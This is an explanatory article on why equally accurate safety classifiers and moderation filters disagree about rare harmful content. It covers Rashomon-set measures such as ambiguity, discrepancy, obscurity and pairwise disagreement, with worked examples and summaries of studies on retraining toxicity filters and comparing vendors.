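# Resampling rare harmful content in safety classifiers and disagreement between equally accurate filters

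## What does it mean for equally accurate filters to disagree about rare harmful content?

A safety classifier, or filter, is a model that labels a message, a prompt or an AI system's response as harmful or acceptable. Social media companies use filters to decide which posts to remove, and chatbot developers use them to screen what users ask and what the chatbot answers. A filter usually computes a score for the input, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of harm, and then compares the score with a threshold to choose a label. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) set the threshold at one half in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, so inputs with scores of 0.62 and 0.48 would get different labels. A developer who wants to catch more harm can lower the threshold, but this also produces more false alarms.

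Harmful content makes up a small share of real traffic, so a filter trained on ordinary traffic gets few examples of it. Developers often change the proportions of harmful and harmless examples in the training data by copying or synthesising harmful ones or discarding harmless ones. This is called resampling or balancing. It may change how many harmful messages a filter catches, and also how often two equally accurate filters label the same message differently. When they do, the message's label depends on which filter a company happened to deploy.

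No published study appears to measure this effect directly on current safety classifiers. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on tabular data such as court or credit records, studies that retrained toxicity classifiers many times, and reports on how class ratios change the behaviour of safety classifiers.

### Accuracy when harm is rare

Prevalence is the share of inputs that are truly harmful. If 500 of 100,000 messages are harmful, the prevalence is 0.5%. A filter that flags nothing is 99.5% accurate on these messages because it classifies the 99,500 harmless ones correctly, but it lets all 500 harmful ones through.

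Now take a filter that catches 400 of the 500 harmful messages and wrongly flags 600 acceptable ones. It makes 700 errors (100 misses and 600 false alarms), so its accuracy is 99.3%. Judged by accuracy alone, it loses to the filter that does nothing. Three other quantities bring out the difference:

- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags: 400 of 500, or 80%. The filter that flags nothing has a recall of zero.
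- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly harmful: 400 of 1,000, or 40%.
- The flag rate is the share of all messages that the filter marks as harmful: 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%.

Training that rewards overall accuracy pulls a model towards the useless solution of labelling everything as the common class. *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods* (Cavus and Biecek, 2024) describes how models trained on imbalanced data generally favour the common class and do much worse on the rare one. Developers rebalance the data to counter this.

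What an accuracy figure means also depends on how common harmful content is in the test data, so a claim that two filters are equally accurate should name the data set. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) report in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* that toxic items make up 8.1% of Jigsaw and 7.7% of WikiDetox, two large collections of online comments, but 42.5% of ToxiGen and 59.4% of HateExplain, which are much smaller. A filter that flags nothing would be 91.9% accurate on Jigsaw and 57.5% accurate on ToxiGen.

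Two filters can match on every summary figure and still flag quite different messages. Suppose filters P and Q each catch 400 of the 500 harmful messages and wrongly flag 600 acceptable ones. Their accuracy, recall, precision and flag rate are identical. But the 100 harmful messages P misses may not overlap with the 100 Q misses, and their false alarms may not overlap either. P and Q would then disagree on 1,400 messages, of which 200 are harmful and 1,200 acceptable.

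P and Q disagree on 1.4% of the traffic, but they both flag only 300 of the 1,700 messages that at least one of them flags. This is a calculated worst case rather than a measurement. It shows why a low overall rate of disagreement offers little reassurance when the harmful class is rare. Almost all the agreement comes from harmless messages that no sensible filter would flag.

### The Rashomon set and predictive multiplicity

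The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this situation in 2001, naming it after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, credits him with bringing the term "Rashomon effect" into modelling, where it refers to the existence of many good models with similar error rates. Breiman worried that if several models fit the data well but differ on which variables matter, it is unclear which to believe. He suggested combining the models into an ensemble. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that this may only recreate the problem, since many different ensembles may also fit the data equally well.

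The shift from explanations to individual decisions owes most to Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Their starting point is a reference model $f_0$, normally the most accurate one available, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The Rashomon set holds every model of the chosen type whose error rate is within the tolerance of the reference model's:

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f : \mathrm{err}(f) \le \mathrm{err}(f_0) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

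Marx and colleagues call this the level set; later authors mostly call it the Rashomon set. A problem has predictive multiplicity if some model in the set classifies at least one input differently from the reference model. This condition is very easy to meet, so Marx and colleagues also proposed two measures of severity. Ambiguity is the share of inputs that at least one model in the set classifies differently from the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs that any single model in the set classifies differently from the reference model.

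Marx and colleagues applied both measures to predictions of whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. Their best-known result covers 5,380 people in a data set that the news organisation ProPublica assembled to examine COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The reference model was the linear classifier with the fewest training errors, which misclassified 32.7% of the people in the training data. Among models with at most one percentage point more error, they found a single model that gave a different prediction from the reference for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one competing model reversed the prediction. This second share, the ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across eight recidivism data sets at the same tolerance.

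These figures are exact for linear classifiers, up to the limits of the solver, because they come from an optimisation program rather than from comparing a handful of trained models. For each person in the data, the program searched for the most accurate linear classifier that contradicted the reference model on that person. If that classifier's error stayed within the tolerance, the person counted towards ambiguity. For discrepancy, the program searched for the classifier within the tolerance that disagreed with the reference model most often.

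How far do such percentages carry over to safety filters? As shares of all traffic, hardly at all, and Marx and colleagues supply the reason in a short bound:

$$\text{discrepancy} \le 2\,\mathrm{err}(f_0) + \varepsilon$$

When two filters give a message opposite labels, one of them must be wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. Two filters with error rates near one third can therefore disagree on up to about two thirds of messages. If each filter instead makes 700 errors in 100,000 messages, the discrepancy at zero tolerance can be at most 1.4%, which filters P and Q reach. In both cases, filters disagree only on messages that one of them gets wrong, and when harmful content is rare, those errors cluster in the small group of messages that are harmful or look harmful.

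*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical image classifiers, cites a result for the typical case called the generalization disagreement equality, under which two independently trained models disagree about as often as a single model errs. It holds for models whose scores, averaged together, match the true frequencies. For a filter with 700 errors, that would mean around 700 disagreements, half the worst case.

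Marx and colleagues oversampled the rarer class in every data set until the classes were equal, mainly so that they could state the tolerance as a plain error rate. They found that oversampling had "a negligible effect" on their measures. Those measures covered every linear model within the tolerance, using court records, so the finding may not hold for neural networks or for a sample of models that a team actually trains.

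### Four measures on one table

Neither ambiguity nor discrepancy measures how many models contradict the reference model on each input. Ambiguity counts an input if even one model differs, whether that is one model in a thousand or half the set. Cavus and Biecek introduced obscurity to fix this. It is the share of models in the set that contradict the reference model on an input, averaged over all inputs. Pairwise disagreement, which Gomez and colleagues use for toxicity classifiers, needs no reference model and measures how often two models from the set give an input different labels.

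Write $n$ for the number of inputs, $M$ for the number of models in the set $R$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ for a function that equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Then:

$$\text{Ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{f\in R}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)\}$$

$$\text{Discrepancy} = \max_{f\in R}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)\}$$

$$\text{Obscurity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{f\in R}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)\}$$

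$$\text{Pairwise disagreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{f,\,g\in R}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)\neq g(x_i)\}$$

The table below compares five invented filters on ten messages, two of them harmful. Filter A is the reference. Each filter makes one error, so all five are 90% accurate and belong to the Rashomon set even at a tolerance of zero.

| Message | Truth | A | B | C | D | E | Filters that contradict A | Pairs that disagree, of 10 |
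|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | flag | flag | flag | pass | flag | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | harmful | pass | flag | flag | flag | pass | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | acceptable | pass | flag | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | acceptable | pass | pass | flag | pass | pass | 1 | 4 |
| 5 to 10 (each) | acceptable | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 | 0 |

Ambiguity: some filter contradicts A on messages 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is four of ten, or 40%.

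A disagrees with B on messages 2 and 3, with C on messages 2 and 4, and with D on messages 1 and 2. It never disagrees with E. The discrepancy is the largest of these counts, two of ten, or 20%, which is also the maximum under the bound for filters with a 10% error rate.

To calculate obscurity, we first add up the contradictions, which gives 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. The formula divides this total by the five models in the set, including A, and by the ten messages, which gives 6/50, or 12%. Leaving A out and dividing by the four competitors instead gives 6/40, or 15%. This choice matters in a small set but hardly at all in a set of forty models.

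Five filters form ten pairs. The last column adds up to 18 disagreements out of 100 combinations of pair and message, so the pairwise disagreement rate is 18%.

So one set of filters yields a disagreement figure of 12%, 18%, 20% or 40%, depending on the measure, and the figure means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. Obscurity can never exceed discrepancy, because an average over models cannot be larger than the value for the worst model. Discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity, because ambiguity counts the worst model's conflicts as well as any others.

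Obscurity also depends on which filter is the reference. If D is the reference, the number of contradictions rises from 6 to 8 and obscurity from 12% to 16%, even though the filters are unchanged. Pairwise disagreement stays at 18% whichever filter is the reference.

Gomez and colleagues report a closely related measure, arbitrariness, which is the share of inputs on which at least two models in the sample disagree. It equals ambiguity when the sample includes the reference model, because two models that disagree cannot both match the reference. If the reference comes from outside the sample, ambiguity can be higher, because the sampled models may all agree with each other but not with the reference.

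Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a conflict ratio for each message, which is the share of models on the losing side of the vote. It runs from 0 (unanimity) to 0.5 (an even split). Message 2 has a conflict ratio of 0.4, and messages 1, 3 and 4 have 0.2. They then calculate the share of inputs whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0 gives the ordinary ambiguity of 40%, while a threshold of 0.2 leaves only message 2 and gives 10%. Ordinary ambiguity counts the lone dissent on message 4 and the closer vote on message 2 equally, although they differ for most practical purposes.

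The filters in the table are equally accurate, but B flags messages more readily than A. A flags one message in ten and has a recall of 50%. B flags three in ten and has a recall of 100%, with one false alarm. Part of their disagreement comes from this difference in how readily they flag, rather than from ranking the messages differently by how harmful they are. Equally accurate filters can differ in this way, and changing the class ratio of the training data could cause such a difference.

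### How close counts as equal?

Everything above depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. A larger tolerance admits more models, so ambiguity and discrepancy can only increase or stay the same. Gomez and colleagues observe that there is no standard way to choose it and that most papers show results for several values. Cavus and Biecek use 0.05 throughout. Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance large enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in deployment, because slightly worse performance on the training data is not a good reason to rule a model out.

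A tolerance that looks strict on balanced data can be far too loose for rare harm. The COMPAS analysis allowed one extra percentage point of error. For the earlier filter with 700 errors in 100,000 messages, that would raise the limit to 1,700 errors. The filter that flags nothing would qualify with its 500 errors. A filter that catches no harm and wrongly flags 1,000 acceptable messages would also qualify, with 1,500 errors. It would be wrong to call these filters "equally good", and we would learn very little about moderation by measuring how much they disagree.

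The number of errors allowed also depends on the form of the tolerance. Marx and colleagues add $\varepsilon$ to the reference error, while Gomez and colleagues multiply the reference error by $1+\varepsilon$. For the filter with 700 errors, a tolerance of 0.01 sets a limit of 1,700 errors in the additive form and 707 in the relative one. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) describes another variant that needs no reference model and keeps every trained model that meets a fixed performance threshold.

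Papers also differ in which data they use to measure error. Marx and colleagues use the training data, which is defensible for simple linear models whose training and test errors are nearly equal. Gomez and colleagues also define their set by training error, but their models are large neural networks. The versions they trained on ToxiGen averaged 98.2% accuracy on the training data and 85.0% on the test data, so similar training accuracy is weaker evidence of similar accuracy in use. Banerjee and colleagues define the set using test data.

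A more principled approach uses the size of the test set to decide when two filters count as equally accurate. If luck could explain the difference between them, there is no evidence that one is better. *On the Inevitability of the Rashomon Effect* (Paes, Cruz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method based on the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. Suppose a filter makes $k$ errors on $n$ test messages. The upper end of its 95% interval is the highest true error rate that would produce $k$ or fewer errors at least 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the lowest true error rate that would produce $k$ or more errors at least 2.5% of the time.

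Lockfisch and colleagues spell out how to get a tolerance from this:

1. Take the most accurate model in the pool and compute the upper end of its interval.
2. Search for the smallest error rate whose own interval starts at that point, so that the two intervals only just touch.
3. Treat every model with an error rate below that value as indistinguishable from the best one.

The cut-off for counting a model as equally accurate depends heavily on the amount of test data. On a breast ultrasound task with 156 test images, the best model of one type had an error rate of 9.6% and the cut-off was 21.8%, so a model with more than twice as many errors could still count as equal. On a blood cell task with 3,421 test images, the best model of the same type had an error rate of 0.7% and the cut-off was 1.4%.

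For rare harm, how well a test can tell filters apart often depends on the number of harmful test messages rather than the size of the whole test set. For the filter with 700 errors in 100,000 messages, the procedure gives a cut-off of about 810 errors, a tolerance of roughly 0.1 percentage points. Recall depends only on the 500 harmful messages, of which the filter missed 100. The procedure cannot separate this filter from one that misses about 138, so filters with a recall of 80% and 73% would pass as equals even in a test set of 100,000 messages.

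Lockfisch and colleagues point out that checking whether two intervals overlap is not a proper test of equality and can miss small but real differences, so the set includes too many models. They also apply McNemar's test, which uses only the inputs where exactly one of two models is right and checks whether one model is right on significantly more of them. For one architecture on abdominal scans, the interval method excluded only two of 50 models, whereas McNemar's test, with the best model as the reference, left only 12.2% of the other 49 indistinguishable from it on the test data. McNemar's test does not measure disagreement either. Filters P and Q disagree on 1,400 messages and each is right on 700 of them, so the test would find no difference between them.

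In their toxicity experiments, Gomez and colleagues set the method's confidence parameter at 95%, which gave a tolerance of 0.016 and kept 35 of their 40 retrained ToxiGen models. At 50% they kept 38, and at 1% they kept all 40. Raising the confidence level admits fewer models here, but in the account of Lockfisch and colleagues it widens the intervals and admits more.

### More models reveal more conflicts

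*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calls listing the whole Rashomon set generally intractable for models as complex as neural networks. Researchers therefore train a number of models, discard those outside the tolerance, and treat the rest as a sample. The size of that sample affects the results.

Take a borderline input, one that lies close to the decision boundary or on which informed people disagree. Suppose that 5% of all the models a team might train would contradict the reference model on it. The chance that at least one of $m$ independently trained models does so is

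$$1-(1-0.05)^m$$

A team that trained ten models would report about 40% of such inputs as ambiguous, and a team that trained forty would report about 87%. The second team's filters would be no less consistent, and the percentage would be higher only because the team trained more models.

Adding models to the sample can never lower ambiguity, because any conflict already found still counts. It can't lower discrepancy either, because discrepancy is a maximum over models. Expected pairwise disagreement doesn't depend on the number of models. For the input above, two randomly chosen models differ with probability $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95$, or 9.5%, whether the sample has ten models or forty. Obscurity is nearly as stable, provided that the reference model stays the same.

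Group size can distort a comparison of training recipes without anyone noticing. If filters trained on resampled data pass the tolerance more often than filters trained on the original data, more of them enter the set, and this alone raises their ambiguity. In the toxicity experiments of Gomez and colleagues, 35 models trained on ToxiGen and 16 trained on Jigsaw survived the selection. An input on which 5% of models dissent would show up as a conflict about 83% of the time in a group of 35 and 56% of the time in a group of 16, so the pairwise figures from these experiments are safer to compare.

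Even a large sample of models can miss much of the disagreement if the models are too similar. Marx and colleagues also tried sampling on the COMPAS data, which takes less computation than an exact search. They trained 1,100 linear models that differed only in the kind and strength of a penalty on large coefficients, and found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, where the exact search had found 44% and 17%. They conclude that such sampling can detect multiplicity but cannot rule it out. This seems right, but the exact figures also seem to overstate the practical problem, because they include classifiers that an optimiser built solely to contradict the reference model on one person, which no team would produce by accident. A sample instead shows how much disagreement a particular way of building models tends to produce, which can be much less than the data permit.

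Varying the training data is an efficient way to get a more diverse sample of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues showed this with decision trees on artificial data in which half of the test points had random 50/50 labels. Ten thousand trees trained on the same 8,000 points largely agreed with one another even on the random half, although they varied in depth, splitting rule and random seed. Two hundred trees, each trained on its own random draw of 800 of those points, came much closer to reflecting the true randomness. On US census data, 253 trees trained on one fixed sample to predict employment again produced fewer conflicting predictions than 253 trained on varied samples.

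Many studies of neural networks vary much less than that. Lockfisch and colleagues changed only the random starting values of the last layer, and Gomez and colleagues changed only the random seed, which sets those starting values and the order of the training data. The ambiguity measured in such studies is best read as a lower bound. Random resampling adds more variation because each run may copy or discard different examples, so studies that draw a fresh resample for every model will detect conflicts that can't be detected with one fixed resample.

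## How much do equally accurate moderation filters disagree?

The most direct measurements come from Gomez and colleagues, who trained the same toxicity filter dozens of times and counted how often the copies disagreed. They chose as their reference model the most accurate of the eight toxicity detectors that had more than 3,000 downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the beginning of 2024. This was ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a language model with about 355 million parameters. Its makers had fine-tuned it (trained it further for one task) on ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of harmless statements and mostly implicit hate speech.

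The team then tried to reproduce it. They used 60 trial runs to choose settings such as the learning rate. With those settings fixed, they fine-tuned the same underlying model 40 times on the same 4,601 human-labelled statements, changing only the random seed. Of the 40 filters, 35 fell within the tolerance. To check that the results did not depend on one model or one data set, they repeated the experiment with a smaller model (about 124 million parameters) and 100,000 comments from Jigsaw. They trained 20 filters and kept 16.

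The table gives pairwise disagreement and arbitrariness (any conflict within the group) on four test sets.

| Test set | Accuracy of the ToxiGen reference model | ToxiGen filters: pairwise disagreement | ToxiGen filters: arbitrariness | Jigsaw filters: pairwise disagreement | Jigsaw filters: arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 83.4% | 6.8% | 28.6% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| DynaHate | 58.1% | 8.4% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 21.8% |
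| Social Bias Frames | 64.1% | 8.7% | 35.7% | 7.2% | 24.4% |
| HateExplain | 67.8% | 8.0% | 31.9% | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| All four | – | 8.4% | 34.2% | 6.9% | 23.9% |

The overall pairwise figure for the ToxiGen filters is 8.4% in the published table but 8.3% in the text and in the earlier preprint. Either way, a company that retrained such a filter and changed only the random seed would reverse about one decision in twelve on this material. Part of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9% comes from comparing 35 filters with 16, but pairwise disagreement is also somewhat lower for the Jigsaw filters.

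The tolerance hardly affects these results. When Gomez and colleagues kept all 40 ToxiGen filters, arbitrariness on DynaHate rose only from 34.1% to 35.1%.

### How lopsided are the conflicts?

The pairwise figure suggests milder disagreement than the arbitrariness of 34.2%, which could be read to mean that a third of decisions are a toss-up. Gomez and colleagues encourage that reading by comparing the filters to judges who flip a coin, as part of a legal argument about freedom of expression.

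Filters can only disagree on contested items, so all of the pairwise disagreement must come from the 34.2% of items that are contested. On those items, the share of pairs that disagree is

$$\frac{0.083}{0.342}\approx 0.243$$

If $m$ of $M$ filters are in the minority on an item, the share of pairs that disagree on it is

$$\frac{2m(M-m)}{M(M-1)}$$

If four of the 35 filters dissent on an item, 20.8% of the pairs of filters disagree, and if five dissent, 25.2% do. The observed 24.3% therefore corresponds to between four and five dissenters, a split of roughly 14 to 86, as Gomez and colleagues also state. A company that picked one of the 35 filters at random would get the minority label on such an item about one time in seven. For the Jigsaw filters, the same calculation gives two or three dissenters out of 16.

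These splits are implied by an average, and some items may have come much closer to an even split, but the average limits how many. When a minority of 12 or more filters dissents on an item, at least 46.4% of pairs disagree, and when only one dissents, 5.7% do. If more than 46% of the contested items had 12 or more dissenters, the average would exceed 24.3%. So over two thirds of the filters agreed on more than half of the contested items. The term "coin flip" therefore overstates the disagreement on most of them.

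However, two filters can agree and both be wrong. A typical ToxiGen filter was wrong on 15% of ToxiGen's own test items, so two of them could have disagreed on up to 30%, but they disagreed on only 6.8%. Since exactly one filter is wrong in each disagreement, about 3.4 points of each filter's 15% were errors that the other avoided, and both filters made the remaining 11.6 points. A filter trained with a different seed therefore avoided fewer than a quarter of the first filter's mistakes. The 6.8% disagreement rate is also less than half of what the generalization disagreement equality predicts, which fits the earlier point that varying only the seed produces rather similar models.

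### Which statements attract conflict?

Conflicts were more common for some targets of abuse than for others. Gomez and colleagues report that the ToxiGen filters gave conflicting labels to about 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements and about 30% of misogynist or misandrist ones. The gap was wider for the Jigsaw filters, where conflicts were more than twice as common for racist statements as for misogynist or misandrist ones. The paper also gives rates of 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynist or misandrist statements, without specifying which filters. Misogynist or misandrist statements had the lower rate in each comparison, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

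ToxiGen contains about the same number of examples for each target group, and Gomez and colleagues suggest that this may have spread the conflicts more evenly. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two sets of filters also differ in model size, amount of training data and definition of toxicity. It also concerns the balance between target groups, not between harmful and harmless examples.

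To test whether filters disagree mainly where people do, Gomez and colleagues divided the items in four data sets into those that every human annotator labeled the same way and those on which at least one dissented. The filters disagreed more on the second kind, but they also often disagreed on items with unanimous labels. The researchers take this as a sign that filters add arbitrariness of their own. Their bar charts of this comparison have no printed values, so the size of the difference is hard to state exactly.

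Unanimous labels are weaker evidence that an item is easy when few people labelled it. ToxiGen and HateExplain used three annotators per item. If one reader in five would dissent from the majority view of a statement, three annotators would still all agree on it 52% of the time, but eight would all agree only 17% of the time. Some items in a third data set, Measuring Hate Speech, had a single annotator, so their labels were automatically unanimous. The fourth, WikiDetox, is a better test because it had at least eight annotators per item, and there too the filters disagreed more on items that had divided the annotators.

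### Hard test sets and unchanged class ratios

Gomez and colleagues chose their four main test sets because the sets were designed to challenge toxicity filters. Most of the toxic statements in ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames contain no slurs or swear words, and DynaHate's creators used a model in the loop to find sentences that would fool it. On the three sets other than ToxiGen, the reference model labelled only 58% to 68% of items correctly. About 43.7% of DynaHate is toxic, so a filter that labelled everything acceptable would score around 56.3%, barely below the reference model's 58.1%. Calling filters "equally good" means little when they all perform this poorly on the test material.

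Ordinary traffic contains far more easy messages, which should lower the disagreement rate. The closest thing to a check is WikiDetox, a collection of Wikipedia comments, 7.7% of which are toxic. On these comments, all 40 ToxiGen filters together had an arbitrariness of 26.5% and a pairwise disagreement of 6.3%. The 20 Jigsaw filters had only 4.7% and 1.3%, but WikiDetox is part of the Jigsaw data, so they had probably seen many of these comments in training. Filters evidently don't always agree when harm is rare, since two ToxiGen filters disagreed on nearly as many comments as were toxic.

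These results don't measure the effect of resampling, because every filter within a group was trained on the same examples in the same proportions. Comparing the groups doesn't isolate that effect either. The filters trained on ToxiGen, which is far more balanced than Jigsaw, disagreed more, but they also had less than a twentieth as many training examples.

The experiment does provide a baseline for how often filters disagree when only the seed changes. If filters trained on resampled data disagreed on 9% of items, that alone would be little evidence that resampling had an effect, since a change of seed might account for 8 of those percentage points. Only disagreement above the seed-only baseline, measured on the same test items, could count as an effect of resampling.

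### Retraining newer safety classifiers

Developers of recent safety classifiers sometimes retrain them with several random seeds, but they usually report how much the overall score varies rather than how many individual labels change. The score is usually F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a filter that weighs a "safe" and an "unsafe" hypothesis in writing before it decides. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of its F1 score for prompts ranged from 0.10 to 1.08 points (out of 100), depending on the training and test data, and the paper concludes that the filter is stable. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) replaces the written reasoning with internal computation and also concludes, from three seeds, that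 its filter is stable.

This kind of stability is weak evidence that filters agree on individual messages. Filters P and Q from the earlier example have the same precision and recall, and therefore the same F1, but they disagree as often as their error rates allow.

*TRACE* (2026) separately reports the false positive rate, the share of acceptable inputs that a filter flags. The researchers retrained a detector of unsafe responses with three seeds, which also changed the data split. On one benchmark, WildGuard, F1 averaged 0.838 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. The false positive rate averaged 3.5% with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, more than a third of the average.

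With three values, a standard deviation of that size means the highest and lowest rates differ by at least 2.2 points. If the detectors were tested on the same responses, two of them must have disagreed on at least 2.2% of the acceptable ones. Among the 99,500 harmless messages in the earlier example, that would be about 2,190 disagreements, over four times the number of harmful messages. The true number could be much higher, as with P and Q.

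The detectors ranked responses almost equally well. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful response above a random acceptable one, was 0.975 with a standard deviation of 0.001. This suggests that the detectors differed mostly in how readily they flagged responses at the fixed threshold of 0.5.

### Different vendors and policies

The filters in all these experiments had the same design and definition of harm, but filters from different companies usually differ in both. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences through seven systems. Three were dedicated moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Google. The other four were general chat models, all now old, that they prompted to rate hate speech: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

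The researchers built the sentences from a template. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and the researchers added 318,750 positive and 60,000 neutral ones. By changing only the group, they could compare how each system treated the same statement about different people.

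Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The gaps also depended on which group the sentences targeted. For "woke people", scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.943. The standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

Two systems can give the same content different scores but the same label, because their scores aren't on a common scale. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that Mistral's service flags content scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags content scoring above 0.40. If both gave a post 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it, but both would flag a post that scored 0.45 from OpenAI and 0.9 from Mistral. The spread in average scores is therefore a poor measure of how often the systems' labels differ, and it can't be compared with the 8.3% from the retraining experiment.

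Some of the disagreements look like differences in policy. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists, whereas OpenAI's averaged 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes think Mistral's system relies heavily on which group a sentence mentions, while OpenAI's relies heavily on what the sentence expresses about the group. A platform could defend either approach. The experiment also doesn't show that the seven systems are equally accurate. On positive sentences without slurs, the Mistral and Google services had average scores of about 0.1, five times those of the others.

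Filters differ even when they are given the same written policy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) gave eight open models the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism and asked them to classify 11,315 tweets, 17% of them antisemitic. With the best prompt and a majority vote over 30 runs, the top model reached an F1 of 0.66, while two others tied at 0.58. Some models often failed to give a usable answer, and Gemma 12B failed on 15.3% of posts across the prompts tested.

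Filters with nearly identical average scores can also differ consistently on one type of input. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a new filter called LLaDA-Guard has an average F1 of 84.91 on several moderation data sets, and the established filter WildGuard has 84.83. But in a separate test on harmless prompts containing trigger words meant to resemble an attack, LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms, while WildGuard raised more as the number of trigger words grew. WildGuard also flagged nearly a quarter of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. A developer who chose between the two filters by average F1 would not see these false alarms.

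### Different training data

Two filters of the same design can disagree because their training data were labeled using different definitions of harm. In Jigsaw, a comment is toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". In DynaHate, only abuse that targets group characteristics such as religion or gender counts as harmful. A crude insult about someone's cooking would therefore be harmful under Jigsaw's definition but not DynaHate's.

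In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) argue that hate speech classifiers often overfit the definition in their training data set and perform much worse on others. The models Gomez and colleagues downloaded fit this description. The Jigsaw reference model was 95.3% accurate on Jigsaw but only 56.9% to 66.9% on the four main test sets. Retrained filters also tended to contradict one another more when the researchers applied them to data sets with other definitions.

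Even with a fixed definition, the training labels depend partly on chance. If 60% of readers would call a message harmful, its recorded label depends on who annotated it. A different but equally plausible draw of the labels would have produced a different model, with different predictions for some individuals. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) calls this effect observational multiplicity. The paper illustrates it with three linear classifiers trained on three draws of labels for the same points, where four of the points fall on different sides of the boundary depending on the draw.

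Resampling also belongs in this category, since it changes the examples a filter learns from but not the definition. Experiments that vary only the random seed miss this kind of disagreement, but measuring it need not take many models. In tests on tabular data, Frohnapfel and colleagues found that a small set of models could closely approximate the conflict rates of a set of roughly two million, if the small set varied in both training data and model parameters. If this carries over to text, a few dozen such filters might be enough.

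### Noise within a single model

A single filter can also label the same message differently on two occasions if it is built from a chat model. Chat models generate text by drawing each word at random from a list of likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often they draw the less likely ones. A filter that only computes a score has no such random step.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this kind of noise in chat models' refusals. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model classified each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. At a temperature of 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts received more than one verdict across the five runs, depending on the model. At a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most likely word,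 4.9% to 12.0% still did. Larsen attributes the remaining variation to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge.

These rates are not directly comparable with the disagreement between filters, because they count a prompt if any of five runs differs, as arbitrariness does, and because a three-way verdict gives more opportunities to differ than a yes-or-no label. The rates also depend on the judge. For one model, 32% of prompts had mixed verdicts over all 20 runs under one judge and 27.3% under another. The instability was concentrated where the rules are unclear. For that model, 89.3% of copyright-related prompts fell below Larsen's threshold for stability, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, but none of the self-harm prompts did.

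Fine-tuning may increase the noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, across five runs of the same safety test at a temperature of 0.7, results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. This finding too concerns what chat models write rather than how filters label messages. Still, it is a reason to run each filter built on a chat model several times on the same messages before comparing it with another. Otherwise, some of the apparent disagreement between the two may come from one filter's labels changing between runs.

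## How do oversampling, undersampling and filtering change what a filter learns?

If 1,000 of the 100,000 messages in a training set are harmful (a prevalence of 1%), a developer can make the two classes count equally by using one of several resampling methods, or by leaving the data unchanged and penalising errors on harmful messages more heavily. All of these methods tend to raise the scores a filter gives to doubtful messages. They add different amounts of randomness and guesswork, which could affect how often equally accurate filters disagree. The evidence is mostly mathematical theory and tests on tabular data.

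### Copying and weighting harmful examples

In random oversampling, the developer draws harmful examples at random, with replacement, and adds a copy of each one drawn until the classes are equal. This takes 98,000 draws here, so each harmful message gets 98 copies on average. Chance matters little at this ratio, since about 95% of the messages get between 78 and 118 copies. It matters more when the developer makes fewer copies. After 1,000 draws, about 37% of the harmful messages have not been copied.

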